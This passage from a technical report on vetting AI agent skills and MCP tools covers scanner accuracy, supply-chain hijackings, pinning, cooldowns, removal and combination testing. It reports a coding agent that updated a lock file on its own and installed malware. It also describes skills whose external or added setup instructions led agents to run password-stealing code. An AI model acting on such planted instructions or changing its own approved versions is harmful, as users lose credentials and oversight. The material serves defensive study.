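| 0.3% | 176 | 19 | 3,240 | 5% |
| 0.16% | 94 | 10 | 3,245 | 3% |

The number of clean skills flagged hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the skills are clean. A catalogue with fewer malicious skills therefore still produces almost as many alarms to check, but fewer of them are correct. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of skills are malicious, the scanner could wrongly flag only 0.9% of clean skills. When 0.3% are malicious, it could wrongly flag less than 0.3% of clean skills.

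Real scanners are far from that. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested several on a collection in which about half the skills were malicious. The published counts imply these rates for three of them:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Clean skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | 98.4% | about 23% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | about 64% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | about 21% |

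In this test, 80.5% of the Sentry scanner's alarms were correct. In the catalogue of 65,000 skills with 1% malicious, it would catch 640 of the 650 malicious skills but also flag about 15,000 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Buyers should therefore ask what share of clean tools a scanner flags, because the share of correct alarms in a vendor's test depends on how many malicious samples the vendor included.

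Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their own procedure, but that figure has a similar weakness. They drew the clean skills for the test from those the first scan had not flagged, so the test left out the password managers and security tools that cause most of the confusion.

SkillSpector flags many ordinary tools. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran it on the skills that the small firm Workloft uses. It flagged 39 of the 53 and advised against installing 15, almost all of which were official plugins from the companies that make the tools. This was a small test, and it used only the static part of SkillSpector, without the model that could have judged the context. But in the data from Koc and colleagues, the full version also raised a warning about 48.7% of all skills and 32.7% of those that ClawHub rated clean.

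Whether these warnings count as false alarms depends on how an operator uses them. SkillSpector warns about what could go wrong with a skill, and a skill with wide access to private health data deserves such a warning even if its author is honest. ClawHub therefore shows the warnings to users but doesn't block skills because of them. Doing so would have removed 13,633 skills that ClawHub judged clean in its own review.

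Koc and colleagues also report that SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while VirusTotal flagged 150. They take this as evidence that the two scanners find different kinds of risk. But the other 192 skills had no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector flagged all 14 that it is known to have assessed, so its low count doesn't show that it is bad at finding malware.

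### Using several scanners

Adding a second scanner can help, but the operator has to choose which mistakes to reduce. The earlier example, with 1% malicious skills, shows the tradeoff if the second scanner is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently. If the operator acts only when both scanners raise an alarm, they flag about 160 clean skills instead of about 3,200, and 77% of the alarms are correct. But they miss about 124 malicious skills, up from 65. If one alarm is enough, the scanners miss only 6 or 7 malicious skills but flag about 6,300 clean ones.

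ClawHub's three scanners rarely all flag the same skill. At least one flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. This is partly because they check different things. For example, VirusTotal looks for known malware, while SkillSpector looks at the agent's permissions. Instead of requiring the scanners to agree, ClawHub therefore has a model weigh their results, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for almost every skill.

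The model rated 25,504 skills (37.8%) as suspicious. A person spending 15 minutes on each would need about 6,400 hours to check them. Nobody knows how many of these verdicts are right, because the published data contains no human verdicts to compare them with. A warning on more than a third of all skills also gives users little help in choosing between them.

### What gets past review

Some malicious skills get through even where several scanners are in use. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that advertise security checks, including ClawHub. *Technical Report* found at least eight malicious skills still available on ClawHub when the report came out.

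Browser extension stores have had the same problem for much longer. Liu and colleagues cite research by Eriksson, Picazo-Sanchez and Sabelfeld that found 4,410 extensions stealing people's search queries. They also cite a study of the Chrome Web Store by Hsu, Tran and Fass, which found that extensions with notable security problems affected 350 million users. Half of the vulnerable extensions were still unfixed two years after researchers disclosed the problem. These studies show that many bad extensions get through, but not what share Google's vetting stops, because they don't include the extensions Google rejected.

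Other research that Koc and colleagues cite found that many rule-breaking extensions resemble ones the stores had already vetted. Comparing each new submission with known bad ones takes little effort and should catch many of these copies. It would also catch the 85 brand imitations, since they shared 26 lines. It would work less well against a skill for making presentations that Liu and colleagues found. That skill was a copy of a legitimate one, and a reviewer would have to notice three added lines, among nearly 500, that uploaded the user's files.

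### Safe alone, unsafe together

Even a perfect scanner would approve both the mail reader and the mail sender, because neither is malicious and its verdict on each doesn't depend on what else the user has installed. To stop users from combining them, the reviewer would have to reject one of them for everybody, including people who want to send mail but have no tool that reads it.

ClawHub's data contains many approvals of this kind. SkillSpector warned of possible data theft in 1,196 skills that ClawHub rated clean. Koc and colleagues defend these ratings with the example of a skill that summarises e-mail and posts the summary to a channel the user has chosen. If the skill's author discloses this and it fits the skill's purpose, approval is reasonable. But a skill that sends data out can still be the sink in a dangerous combination with another skill that reads private files.

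Per-tool review is still necessary because a malicious tool can do harm on its own. A skill usually runs with all of the user's permissions, so a single malicious one can steal the user's files. If 1% of a catalogue is malicious, an agent with 20 randomly chosen tools has an 18% chance of including at least one malicious tool. If a scanner catches 90% of the malicious tools and the operator removes them, the chance falls to about 2%. A check on combinations can't achieve this if it assumes that every tool does what its author claims.

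Review also produces the capability labels that any later check on combinations needs. OpenClaw now publishes a "Skill Card" for every skill on ClawHub, which lists what the skill can do. ClawHub verifies the card, so users don't have to rely on the publisher's description. OpenAI requires three labels on every MCP tool, stating whether it only reads, whether it can do lasting damage, and whether it interacts with the open world, such as public web pages or arbitrary recipients. This is an improvement, because Afsar found that most tools in the official MCP registry had no such labels.

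These labels don't quite provide the information needed to check combinations of tools. OpenAI's rules allow a tool that works only within a private account to be labeled as not dealing with the open world. The mail reader qualifies because it opens only the user's own mailbox, so a program that relied on this label to detect outside text would miss the messages from strangers.

One wrong label can hide many dangerous combinations. In the earlier example with 20 tools, each of the three tools that can send data out belongs to 20 of the 60 dangerous triples. If a reviewer fails to record that ability for one of the three, the count misses a third of the dangerous triples.

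## Checking updates and removing bad tools

A review verdict applies to the files a reviewer examined on a particular day. ClawHub scans each new version of a skill, and WordPress now scans each plugin release, but a tool can also become dangerous without a new version.

### Why approval expires

The most common change is an update. The author may add a new capability, or someone who has stolen the author's password may publish a malicious version. Tools also change owners. PyPI's rules let a new maintainer take over an abandoned package, as *CHASE* (2026) notes, and developers sometimes sell their browser extensions. People who trusted the old owner then receive updates from the new one.

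Other changes happen outside the tool's files. A script may fetch the latest version of a package each time it runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which such a package was harmless, or didn't exist yet, at the time of review. An attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the unchanged script would install it on its next run. Even a perfect reviewer would have missed the malicious code because it hadn't been published yet. Instructions that link to a web page have the same weakness, since the page's owner can rewrite it at any time.

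Updates also multiply the work of checking combinations. If each of the 20 tools in the earlier example has two updates a month, a reviewer who looks at tools one at a time has 40 rechecks a month. Each tool belongs to 19 pairs, so rechecking every affected pair after every update takes up to 40 × 19 = 760 checks. Doubling the number of tools to 40 would double the individual rechecks to 80 but raise the pair rechecks to as many as 3,120.

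Comparing each tool's capabilities before and after an update saves more work than checking all 190 pairs once a month, which would also leave new versions either running unchecked or waiting for up to a month. A bug fix that leaves the capabilities unchanged creates no new candidate combinations. If an update lets the date formatter send data out, the number of dangerous triples rises from 60 to 80, and the reviewer only has to check the 20 new ones. The comparison works only if the reviewer labels the new version from its files instead of copying the old labels.

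### Two skills cases from 2026

In June 2026 the security company AIR tested what happens when only a linked page changes. Its skill was for building a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google, and it referred agents to a documentation site that AIR owned for the setup steps. According to The Hacker News (2026), the link led to genuine documentation when scanners examined the skill. After people had installed it, AIR rewrote the page, and agents that followed the new steps ran a script that only sent the user's e-mail address to AIR.

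AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed either claim, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The method is better supported. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the skill's submission on GitHub and found that the file was still available there on 23 September, three months after AIR's report.

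A catalogue could require authors to put setup instructions inside the skill, where any later change would count as a new version. If the skill has to link to the instructions instead, the operator has to fetch the linked page again periodically, and the page's owner could still change it between checks.

The second case was a real attack. Most of what is known about it comes from *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. On 2 July 2026 someone copied the code and skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were listed on the marketplace skills.sh, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and keys. Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August.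 Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The skills had been malicious for 22 days, and their install counters had passed 1.7 million in total. Zenity added up the counters of all the skills in the family, so the total counts anyone who installed several skills more than once. Several counters stood near 300,000, and if most users installed the whole family at once, the number of separate installations would be closer to that figure. Most of these installations probably came after the skills turned malicious, because the counters were far lower on 11 July.

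The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI that month. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. Both recorded downloads until 26 July, so they may have stayed available after researchers spotted them. The contrast between these detection times and 22 days suggests that far more people were watching new PyPI packages than changes to skills.

### Hijacked packages and browser extensions

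Trusted software packages have a longer record of turning bad than agent tools do. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. It stole credentials from the machines where it ran and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. A second wave that November hit over 700 packages and exposed about 14,000 secrets at 487 organisations, according to Cloudsmith's *Your upstream is not your friend*. Those packages had legitimate histories and real users, so checking them at first install would have found nothing wrong. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), of Google and its security firm Mandiant, describe a series of large attacks on open-source software continuing through the first half of 2026.

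In March 2026 an attacker took over axios, a widely used JavaScript package for web requests. According to the lead maintainer's account, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attacker impersonated a contact and used a fake Slack workspace and a Teams meeting to get into the maintainer's computer. The same month, attackers published malicious versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces both to a publishing credential exposed through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious LiteLLM versions had over 119,000 downloads in about two and a half hours.

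*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 npm and PyPI hijackings from 2018 to 2026, with 41 malicious releases. The median release was online for 3.1 hours and, among those with a known removal time, none lasted longer than 2.5 days. These are mostly popular packages that many people watch. Less prominent malware has lasted much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019 were available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before anyone publicly reported them. The longest-lived one had replaced an abandoned package. The times below for axios come from Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026).

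| Tool | Catalogue | Malicious version available for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
| axios, March 2026 | npm | about 3 hours | Datadog |
| telnyx, March 2026 | PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI |
| Cloned Paperclip skills, July 2026 | skills.sh | 22 days | Zenity |
| rpc-websocket, found by 2019 | npm | 1,216 days before a public report | *Backstabber's Knife Collection* |
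| A package that stole Amazon cloud credentials, 2021 to 2024 | PyPI | about 3 years 8 months | *CHASE* |

Browser extensions have changed hands by sale and by theft. In June 2020 the developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it to an unknown buyer. Google removed the extension for malware in February 2021. In December 2024 an attacker tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into granting access to its Chrome extension, which had about 400,000 users. By Cyberhaven's account, the malicious update passed Google's review and was available for about 25 hours.

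In their study of the Chrome Web Store, Hsu, Tran and Fass found that extensions containing malware had been in the store for an average of 380 days. That figure covers an extension's whole time in the store, so it overstates the harmful period for any extension that became malicious after it was listed.

### What each defence would have done

Several defences deal with changes after approval, and they would have had very different effects in the three best-documented cases.

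| Defence | Hijacked axios | Cloned skills | AIR's test skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing only the exact approved files | Protected existing users | Protected people who installed before 11 July | No effect, because the skill's files didn't change |
| Reviewing what changed | Would have shown an added package | Would have shown the new setup instructions | Nothing to compare |
| Waiting seven days | Long enough | Too short | No effect |
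| Checking that the usual publisher released it | Would have raised an alarm | No alarm, because the attacker owned the account | No alarm |
| Removal from the catalogue | After about 3 hours | After 22 days | File still on GitHub after three months |

### Pinning and reviewing the difference

Pinning a tool means fixing the version that an installer will accept. The most reliable way uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so an installer that has recorded the approved version's hash will refuse any other version. SANS, a security training organisation, says that organisations were protected if their lock files (lists of exact versions) held axios at an earlier version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were not pinned and took the latest version.

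Pinning a tool to a version number is weaker than pinning it to a hash, because the tool's owner, or an attacker with the owner's access, may be able to attach the same version number to different code. This happened in the attack on Trivy, which *Dependency cooldowns* contrasts with the axios and LiteLLM attacks. For the same reason, PyPI advises that a list of package names and versions isn't a proper lock file unless it also contains hashes.

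A pin covers only the files that were hashed. If a skill's script fetches the latest version of some package, the author must pin that package too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says this would have blocked the attack route that SafeDep demonstrated, with almost no extra work for the author. MCP servers that run on the provider's computers are harder to pin because the user has no files to check. An agent program could record a hash of each tool's name and description and ask for a new review when the hash changes, but the provider could still change the code without changing the description.

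An agent may also change a pinned version without being asked. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that during the LiteLLM attack, a coding agent updated a project's lock file on its own, and the update installed and ran the malware. The owner found out only because the computer was unusually busy. Agents that install software should not have permission to change their own list of approved versions.

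Pinned tools miss security fixes too. *YUL* (2026) points out that an outdated package exposes a project to vulnerabilities that attackers already know and use. Somebody has to review each worthwhile update and pin the new version.

Reviewing an update is faster if the reviewer reads only what changed between versions. A reviewer who compared the malicious presentation skill described earlier with its legitimate original would see little besides the three added lines. If a full review takes 15 minutes, as an initial plugin review did at WordPress, reviewing the 40 monthly updates in the 20-tool example takes ten hours. If reading only the changes took an average of three minutes, a guess for illustration, it would take two hours.

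Reviewers should compare each update with the last approved version. A reviewer who skips a release and then compares only the latest two will miss what changed in the skipped one. The comparison should also use the files that users install, because a published package can differ from its public source code.

### Waiting before a new version installs

An installer with a waiting period, often called a cooldown, ignores a new version until it has been public for a set time. This gives people a chance to find and remove a malicious release before the wait ends.

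Past attacks suggest that even a short wait helps a great deal. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks examined by the software engineer William Woodruff lasted less than a week. In the 12 hijackings that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases (88%), and a three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait. The remaining release has no known removal time, and no other release lasted longer than 2.5 days. Tassio (2026) studied detection times for npm malware more generally and recommends waiting eight days.

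These studies include only attacks that somebody noticed, which makes short waits look more effective than they are. Even some known attacks took longer to detect. In 2022 the developer of the npm package node-ipc added code that erased files on computers in Russia and Belarus, and JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* reports that detection took eight days. The cloned Paperclip skills would have gone undetected even through the 21-day wait that Snyk applies to automatic upgrades.

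Installers have adopted waiting periods quickly. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects with a working configuration for Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes package updates. Of these, 135 turned on its waiting period in the first ten months, and seven days was the most common setting. In July 2026 GitHub made a wait of at least three days the default (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Quoting GitHub Changelog*). Microsoft's code editor VS Code waits only two hours before automatically updating extensions, and skips the wait for trusted publishers. All three March 2026 package hijackings in the table lasted longer than two hours.

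A wait before installing new releases can fail because of how it is set up. The npm installer pnpm now waits one day by default, but it accepts a release less than a day old if no older one meets the request. A wait set up for one project also doesn't protect a developer who installs the same package by hand elsewhere. Dependabot lets security updates skip the wait so that known holes don't stay open.

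A more basic objection is that waiting alone doesn't find bad packages. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait rely on others to install first and get hacked. The LiteLLM case partly supports this, since 13 reports from worried users came before the quarantine. But security companies and volunteers also scan new packages, and researchers apparently found the attacker's two PyPI packages this way. Waiting gives these scanners time to work, so people who wait don't necessarily depend on others getting hacked.

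*On dependency cooldowns* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether waiting would still work if most people did it. Attackers now expect their targets to update quickly, but they might adapt. Malware that stays inactive for two weeks would outlast a one-week wait unless a scanner recognised it from its code. Woodruff also accepts that some attackers will evade detection, as LWN reports, but still expects a seven-day wait to avoid most attacks.

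For agent skills, the bigger problem is probably that too few people examine updates. A company that makes its agents wait a week before installing each skill update gains little if nobody examines the update during that week. It would do better to use the week to review the changes itself.

The free-rider essay proposes that the catalogue hold every release in a queue before anyone can install it. Scanners would examine the release, the public could see what had changed, and the catalogue would notify all the maintainers. These notices could be very effective against hijackings, because the real maintainers would learn of a release they hadn't made. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds new packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition. A queue also protects users who never change a setting, though urgent security fixes would need a faster route.

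### Checking who published an update

Some registries let a project name the automated build system that is allowed to publish its releases. The registry then attaches a signed record of where each release came from. An attacker who has stolen only a password or publishing credential may not be able to produce the usual record, so an installer can treat a missing record as a warning.

Since November 2025, pnpm has offered a setting that blocks a release if its proof of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found that it would have blocked 17 of 41 malicious releases. It can't block releases of a package that never had such proof, and only 17.5% of 1,654 attacked npm packages had it. The setting also blocks none of the 119 malicious versions that attackers published through projects' own approved build systems.

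The rule also causes problems for ordinary users. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. A single release, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of those failures. The rule blocked 7.6% of recently updated packages.

Even so, checking the publisher works well with a waiting period. The rule flagged all five malicious releases that a one-day wait would have let through, so together they would have stopped all 41. A registry can also refuse uploads made with stored credentials. That would have blocked the 20 releases whose attackers had only a stolen credential, but none of the 21 whose attackers controlled the maintainer's account.

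Neither measure would have helped with the cloned skills. The attacker had created the account used to publish them, so any signature would have been valid.

### Quarantine and remote removal

A quarantine stops new downloads while somebody investigates. PyPI can quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it, as it did with telnyx. That automatic quarantine came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, which was slower than the 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM. Automatic quarantine may still help most when no staff are available.

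Removing a tool from one site often leaves copies elsewhere. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied 2,289 malicious versions of packages for the programming language Go. Go's installer normally fetches packages through a Google service that keeps its own copies. Of the malicious versions that had disappeared from GitHub, at least 99.4% were still available through that service. After the researchers reported them, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions. Skill catalogues have the same problem, because many of them copy their listings from GitHub and from each other.

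Removing a tool from a catalogue also doesn't affect copies that people have already installed. Browser makers can disable installed extensions, as Google did with The Great Suspender. For packages, GitHub warns projects that use known malware, and its *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* says that these warnings now cover eight package ecosystems. Users of the cloned skills had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

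Agent programs could check a shared list of withdrawn tools at start-up and refuse to load any tool on it. The list would need strong protection, because anyone who could edit it could disable legitimate tools everywhere. It also wouldn't undo the theft of passwords or keys. Zenity advises affected users to replace every one that the malware could have read.

### What to measure

Operators should measure time to removal from when the malicious version or page first appears, and it helps to separate the time before the first report from the time after it. LiteLLM's 2 hours 32 minutes included 1 hour 19 minutes before anyone reported it and 1 hour 12 minutes of response, so faster handling of reports could have cut the total nearly in half. For the cloned skills, the response took less than 12 hours out of 22 days, so only earlier detection would have made much difference. Operators should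 report the median along with the slowest cases, because a few long-lived tools can greatly raise the average. They should also say how they look for bad tools, since an operator who never looks will have few long removal times to report.

The number of installs before removal shows how many people a delay affected. The Amazon credential stealer had 37,100 downloads in three years and eight months, while LiteLLM had more than three times as many in two and a half hours. Operators should count separate machines where they can and exclude installs from before the tool became malicious, unless those copies updated automatically.

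The share of installed sets with every tool pinned is more informative than the share of tools pinned. If 90% of tools are pinned, independently of one another, only 12% of 20-tool sets are fully pinned (0.9²⁰). In the other 88%, at least one tool can change without a new review. After it changes, any approval of a pair that includes it applies to a version the agent no longer uses.

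## Choosing which tools and combinations to test first

Operators can't closely examine every tool after every update, let alone run every pair of tools together, so how much risk they remove depends on what they test first. They could start with the tools that most people rely on, and the package registry npm shows how much this can achieve.

### A few packages carry much of npm

An npm package often depends on other packages, which depend on others in turn, and the installer fetches all of them automatically. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu et al., 2019) traced these dependencies among 676,539 packages up to April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. At least 134,000 other packages depended, directly or indirectly, on each of the five most influential packages. Twenty maintainers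 could together affect more than half of the registry.

The researchers then calculated how much of this trust would remain unchecked if npm vetted the most influential packages or maintainers first.

| Who or what npm vets | Unvetted packages or maintainers behind an average install |
|---|---|
| 140 maintainers | Half as many maintainers |
| 600 maintainers | Fewer than 5 maintainers |
| 300 packages | Half as many packages |
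| 1,500 packages | A tenth as many packages |
| 4,000 packages | One twenty-fifth as many packages |

Three hundred packages were only 0.04% of the registry, but npm would also have to vet their updates. One new release of each of the top 400 packages changed more than 100,000 lines of code in total.

Attackers don't always choose the most influential packages, either. In 2018, one attacker took over event-stream, although 1,165 other packages had at least as much reach. Another hijacked eslint-scope, which ranked below 347 other packages on a measure that includes developers' tools. Vetting the top 300 packages would probably have missed both.

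*How many dependencies an npm package and project has* (2026) points out that nobody seems to have repeated the counts of 79 packages and 39 maintainers since 2018. Its samples suggest that about half of npm packages have no dependencies, so a minority with very many raises the average. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, found an average of 83.7 dependencies in 50 popular npm projects. That average is close to 79 but doesn't confirm it, because it includes packages that only a project's developers install.

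Newer studies confirm the concentration. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) searched the dependencies of 1.08 million packages for 1,515 known vulnerabilities. Seven of the vulnerabilities accounted for a quarter of the cases they found, and 23 accounted for half.

He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated attacks on npm as it stood in September 2023. In each attack, someone took over one of the 1,000 most influential packages and published a malicious update. The maintainers of a few defended packages reviewed every update to the packages they used before accepting it. Defending 20 packages reduced the average share of downloads affected by 12%, and defending 100 reduced it by 30%. If npm let these maintainers also fix the versions of indirect dependencies for everyone downstream, the reductions would be 51% and 76%. These are best cases,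 because the simulated reviewers recognised every malicious update immediately. (The title refers to pinning only direct dependencies. For applications, the researchers recommend a lock file that covers everything.)

They also compared five ways of choosing which packages to defend. The best was multiplying a package's downloads by its centrality, which measures how many dependency paths run through it. This worked better than using either number alone.

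An npm package is influential mainly because other packages require it, whereas users mostly choose agent tools, such as skills and MCP servers, directly. A tool's influence therefore depends more on how many installed sets contain it and what else is in those sets.

### Mozilla's short list

Mozilla reserves full human review for a short list of Firefox add-ons called Recommended Extensions. In 2020 the list had just over 100 extensions, according to Mozilla's *Openness and security* (2020), and a person reviewed every version of them before release. The store received more than 20,000 new versions a month and had more than 20,000 extensions, so the list covered about 0.5% of them. Other listings carried a warning that a person might not have reviewed them, and some developers complained that this would put users off.

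According to Mozilla's *Recommended extensions*, curators look for extensions that are safe, work exceptionally well, are pleasant to use and appeal to an international audience. The resulting list doesn't rank extensions by risk. A clumsy extension with a million users could be left off, although a malicious update to it would do far more damage than one to a polished extension with a thousand users. The list helps people who want a safe choice, but operators need another method to decide what reviewers should test first.

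A short list does keep the workload predictable. If 100 extensions each release one version a month, reviewers have 100 versions to check each month, no matter how many other extensions are submitted. Mozilla's *Important update* reports up to four times as many submissions with no matching rise in review capacity, so a predictable workload matters more now. Only a small percentage of submissions go to manual review, and those can wait three days to five weeks.

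In the forum thread *What does the path to Recommended actually look like for an AI extension?*, a Mozilla representative explains that the list of Recommended extensions has stayed small because staff can monitor only so many. Mozilla hopes better tools will soon let it add more.

A similar list for agent tools would greatly reduce the number of combinations to test. A catalogue of 65,000 tools has 2.1 billion pairs, but a list of 100 has 4,950.

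### Covering many combinations with few tests

Software testers have long faced a similar problem with settings, because a program may fail only when two or three of them have particular values. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied real failures between 1999 and 2004 to see how many settings or inputs it took to cause them. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that most failures needed only one or two, and progressively fewer needed three or more. For a web server, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures, and two values together caused another 30%. Almost 90% of the server's failures needed three or fewer. The researchers had found no failure that needed seven.

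If that pattern holds, tests that cover every combination of three settings should find nearly all the faults. This takes few tests because each one covers many combinations. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of a system with ten on/off switches. Testing every possible arrangement would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests. The ten switches form 120 triples, each with eight possible settings, so there are 960 combinations to cover. Every test sets all ten switches and therefore covers 120 combinations, one for each triple. Thirteen well-chosen tests can cover all 960. Such a list of tests is called a covering array.

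The savings grow with the number of switches. A system with 34 switches has 17 billion possible arrangements, but Kuhn covers every triple with 33 tests. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of switches, because each switch needs its own pattern of on and off across the tests, and adding one test roughly doubles the number of usable patterns. The proven minimum for covering every pair of on/off switches is 6 tests for ten switches, 10 for 100, and 20 for 65,000.

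### Why agents need far more runs

Covering every pair of skills in a catalogue the size of ClawHub with only twenty tests is impractical, because the agent would have to run each test with about half the catalogue enabled, or some 32,500 skills. Even if it could load them, we would learn little about how it behaves with a normal set.

Suppose instead that each run uses ten tools. A run then covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. Dividing the total number of pairs by 45, or the total number of triples by 120, gives the fewest runs that could cover them all.

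| Tools | Combinations to cover | Runs with ten tools each | Tests if tools were on/off switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 pairs | at least 110 | 10 |
| 100 | 161,700 triples | at least 1,348 | not calculated |
| 65,000 | 2.1 billion pairs | at least 47 million | 20 |

Limiting the size of each set makes the number of runs grow as fast as the number of pairs, rather than logarithmically.

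Even 110 runs would not thoroughly test 100 tools, because an agent can ignore a tool it has loaded, whereas a switch always has a setting. Each run would load ten tools, which form 45 pairs, but the agent may use just two or three of the tools for its task. To test the other pairs, someone would have to write tasks that call for them.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* that the same test can also give different results from one run to the next. If an agent carries out a harmful chain in 10% of runs, a single run will usually miss it. It takes 29 runs of each test to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹), which would raise the total from 110 runs to 3,190.

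NIST's finding also concerns accidental faults, whereas an attacker may look for a combination that the tester left out. If an operator has tested 95% of pairs, the remaining 5% might cause few accidents but still give an attacker many pairs to try.

Covering arrays are better suited to the agent's settings than to its tools. A company might want to know whether a dangerous pair of tools behaves differently when memory is on, when the agent can browse the web, or when it must ask before running commands. With ten such on/off settings, 13 configurations would cover every combination of values for any three settings, although the company would still need to run each configuration repeatedly.

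When full coverage is impractical, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) suggests measuring the share of combinations that a set of tests covers. For example, an operator could report that its tests covered 60% of the pairs of tools installed together on its agents. That would be more informative than the number of tests, but it gives a calculator and a date formatter the same weight as a mail reader and a mail sender.

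### Looking for conflicts in an agent's plans

*SkillFuzz* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) spends a fixed testing budget on the combinations that seem most likely to conflict. Many agents write a plan before they act, so SkillFuzz examines the plan without running any tools. Each test therefore uses few resources, and a catalogue operator doesn't need working accounts or realistic data for every skill.

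A language model reads each skill and summarises what it needs, what it changes and what it must leave alone. A program then discards skills that have little to do with the task and ranks pairs of the remaining skills by how much they conflict, for instance because both change the same thing or their rules contradict each other. Skills with vague instructions get extra priority.

The search then works as follows:

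1. A model plans the task without any skills, which gives a baseline.
2. The program chooses a promising set of skills and adds one more, up to a maximum of five.
3. The model writes three plans for the same task with those skills.
4. The program measures how far each plan has drifted from the baseline. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts their similarity from 1. It ignores drift below 0.15 and treats drift of 0.5 or more as severe.
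5. If a plan has drifted, a second model looks for an aim that neither the task nor any single skill called for.
6. New and severe findings steer the search towards similar skills, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

Hu and colleagues tried this with 196 skills, ten tasks and eight planning models, and found 1,188 unintended aims. Some were merely annoying, such as turning an edited document into an unrequested MP3. In more serious cases, one plan sent a user's audio to an outside transcription service, and another altered financial data that the agent was only supposed to read.

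Findings ranged from 40 with GPT-4.1-mini to 257 with the smallest DeepSeek model. Larger models in the same DeepSeek family produced fewer, so the strongest models of late 2026 might drift less than these.

#### Does the search find more than chance?

The researchers compared SkillFuzz with a random search on one task, giving each 1,000 attempts.

| Search | Pairs covered | Unintended aims found | With severe drift | Average skills in a set with a finding |
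|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFuzz | 39.7% | 116 | 90 | 4.28 |
| Random | 94.5% | 121 | 64 | 3.05 |
| SkillFuzz without the skill summaries to guide it | 12.8% | 101 | 55 | 4.56 |

SkillFuzz covered fewer than half as many pairs as the random search but found 41% more severe cases. Some of this advantage could come from its larger sets, because severe drift was more common in larger sets. But the version without the summaries used slightly larger sets than SkillFuzz and found the fewest severe cases of the three, so the summaries seem to help. The comparison covers only one task and one small model, so the size of the advantage could be quite different for other tasks or models.

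It is unclear whether testing only pairs of skills is enough. Severe drift was rare with one skill but appeared in 66.5% of plans with five. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the risk comes from the skills' combined instructions. Interactions between pairs could be enough to explain the increase, because five skills contain ten pairs. If each pair had an independent 10.4% chance of causing severe drift, the rate for five skills would be 1 − 0.896¹⁰, which is close to the observed 66.5%. The search also tends to add skills to sets that have already caused problems, which could raise the figure for large sets. To find out whether a pair is causing the drift, a tester can remove skills one at a time and check whether the drift remains.

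#### What a changed plan proves

A drifted plan is evidence that the skills changed what the agent intended to do. Drift alone isn't a fault, because people install skills to change how an agent works. It also doesn't show that the agent would carry out the plan.

To check this, Hu and colleagues gave the 98 highest-risk sets to a different agent, based on Claude, which made its own plan and acted on it in an isolated environment. The predicted behaviour appeared in 79 of the 98 cases (80.6%). This is strong support for the highest-ranked findings, but the rate among all 1,188 findings is probably lower. The study also doesn't give a rate for sets with little drift, which would show how well drift separates risky sets from harmless ones. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, both identified the unintended aims and judged whether they had appeared, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

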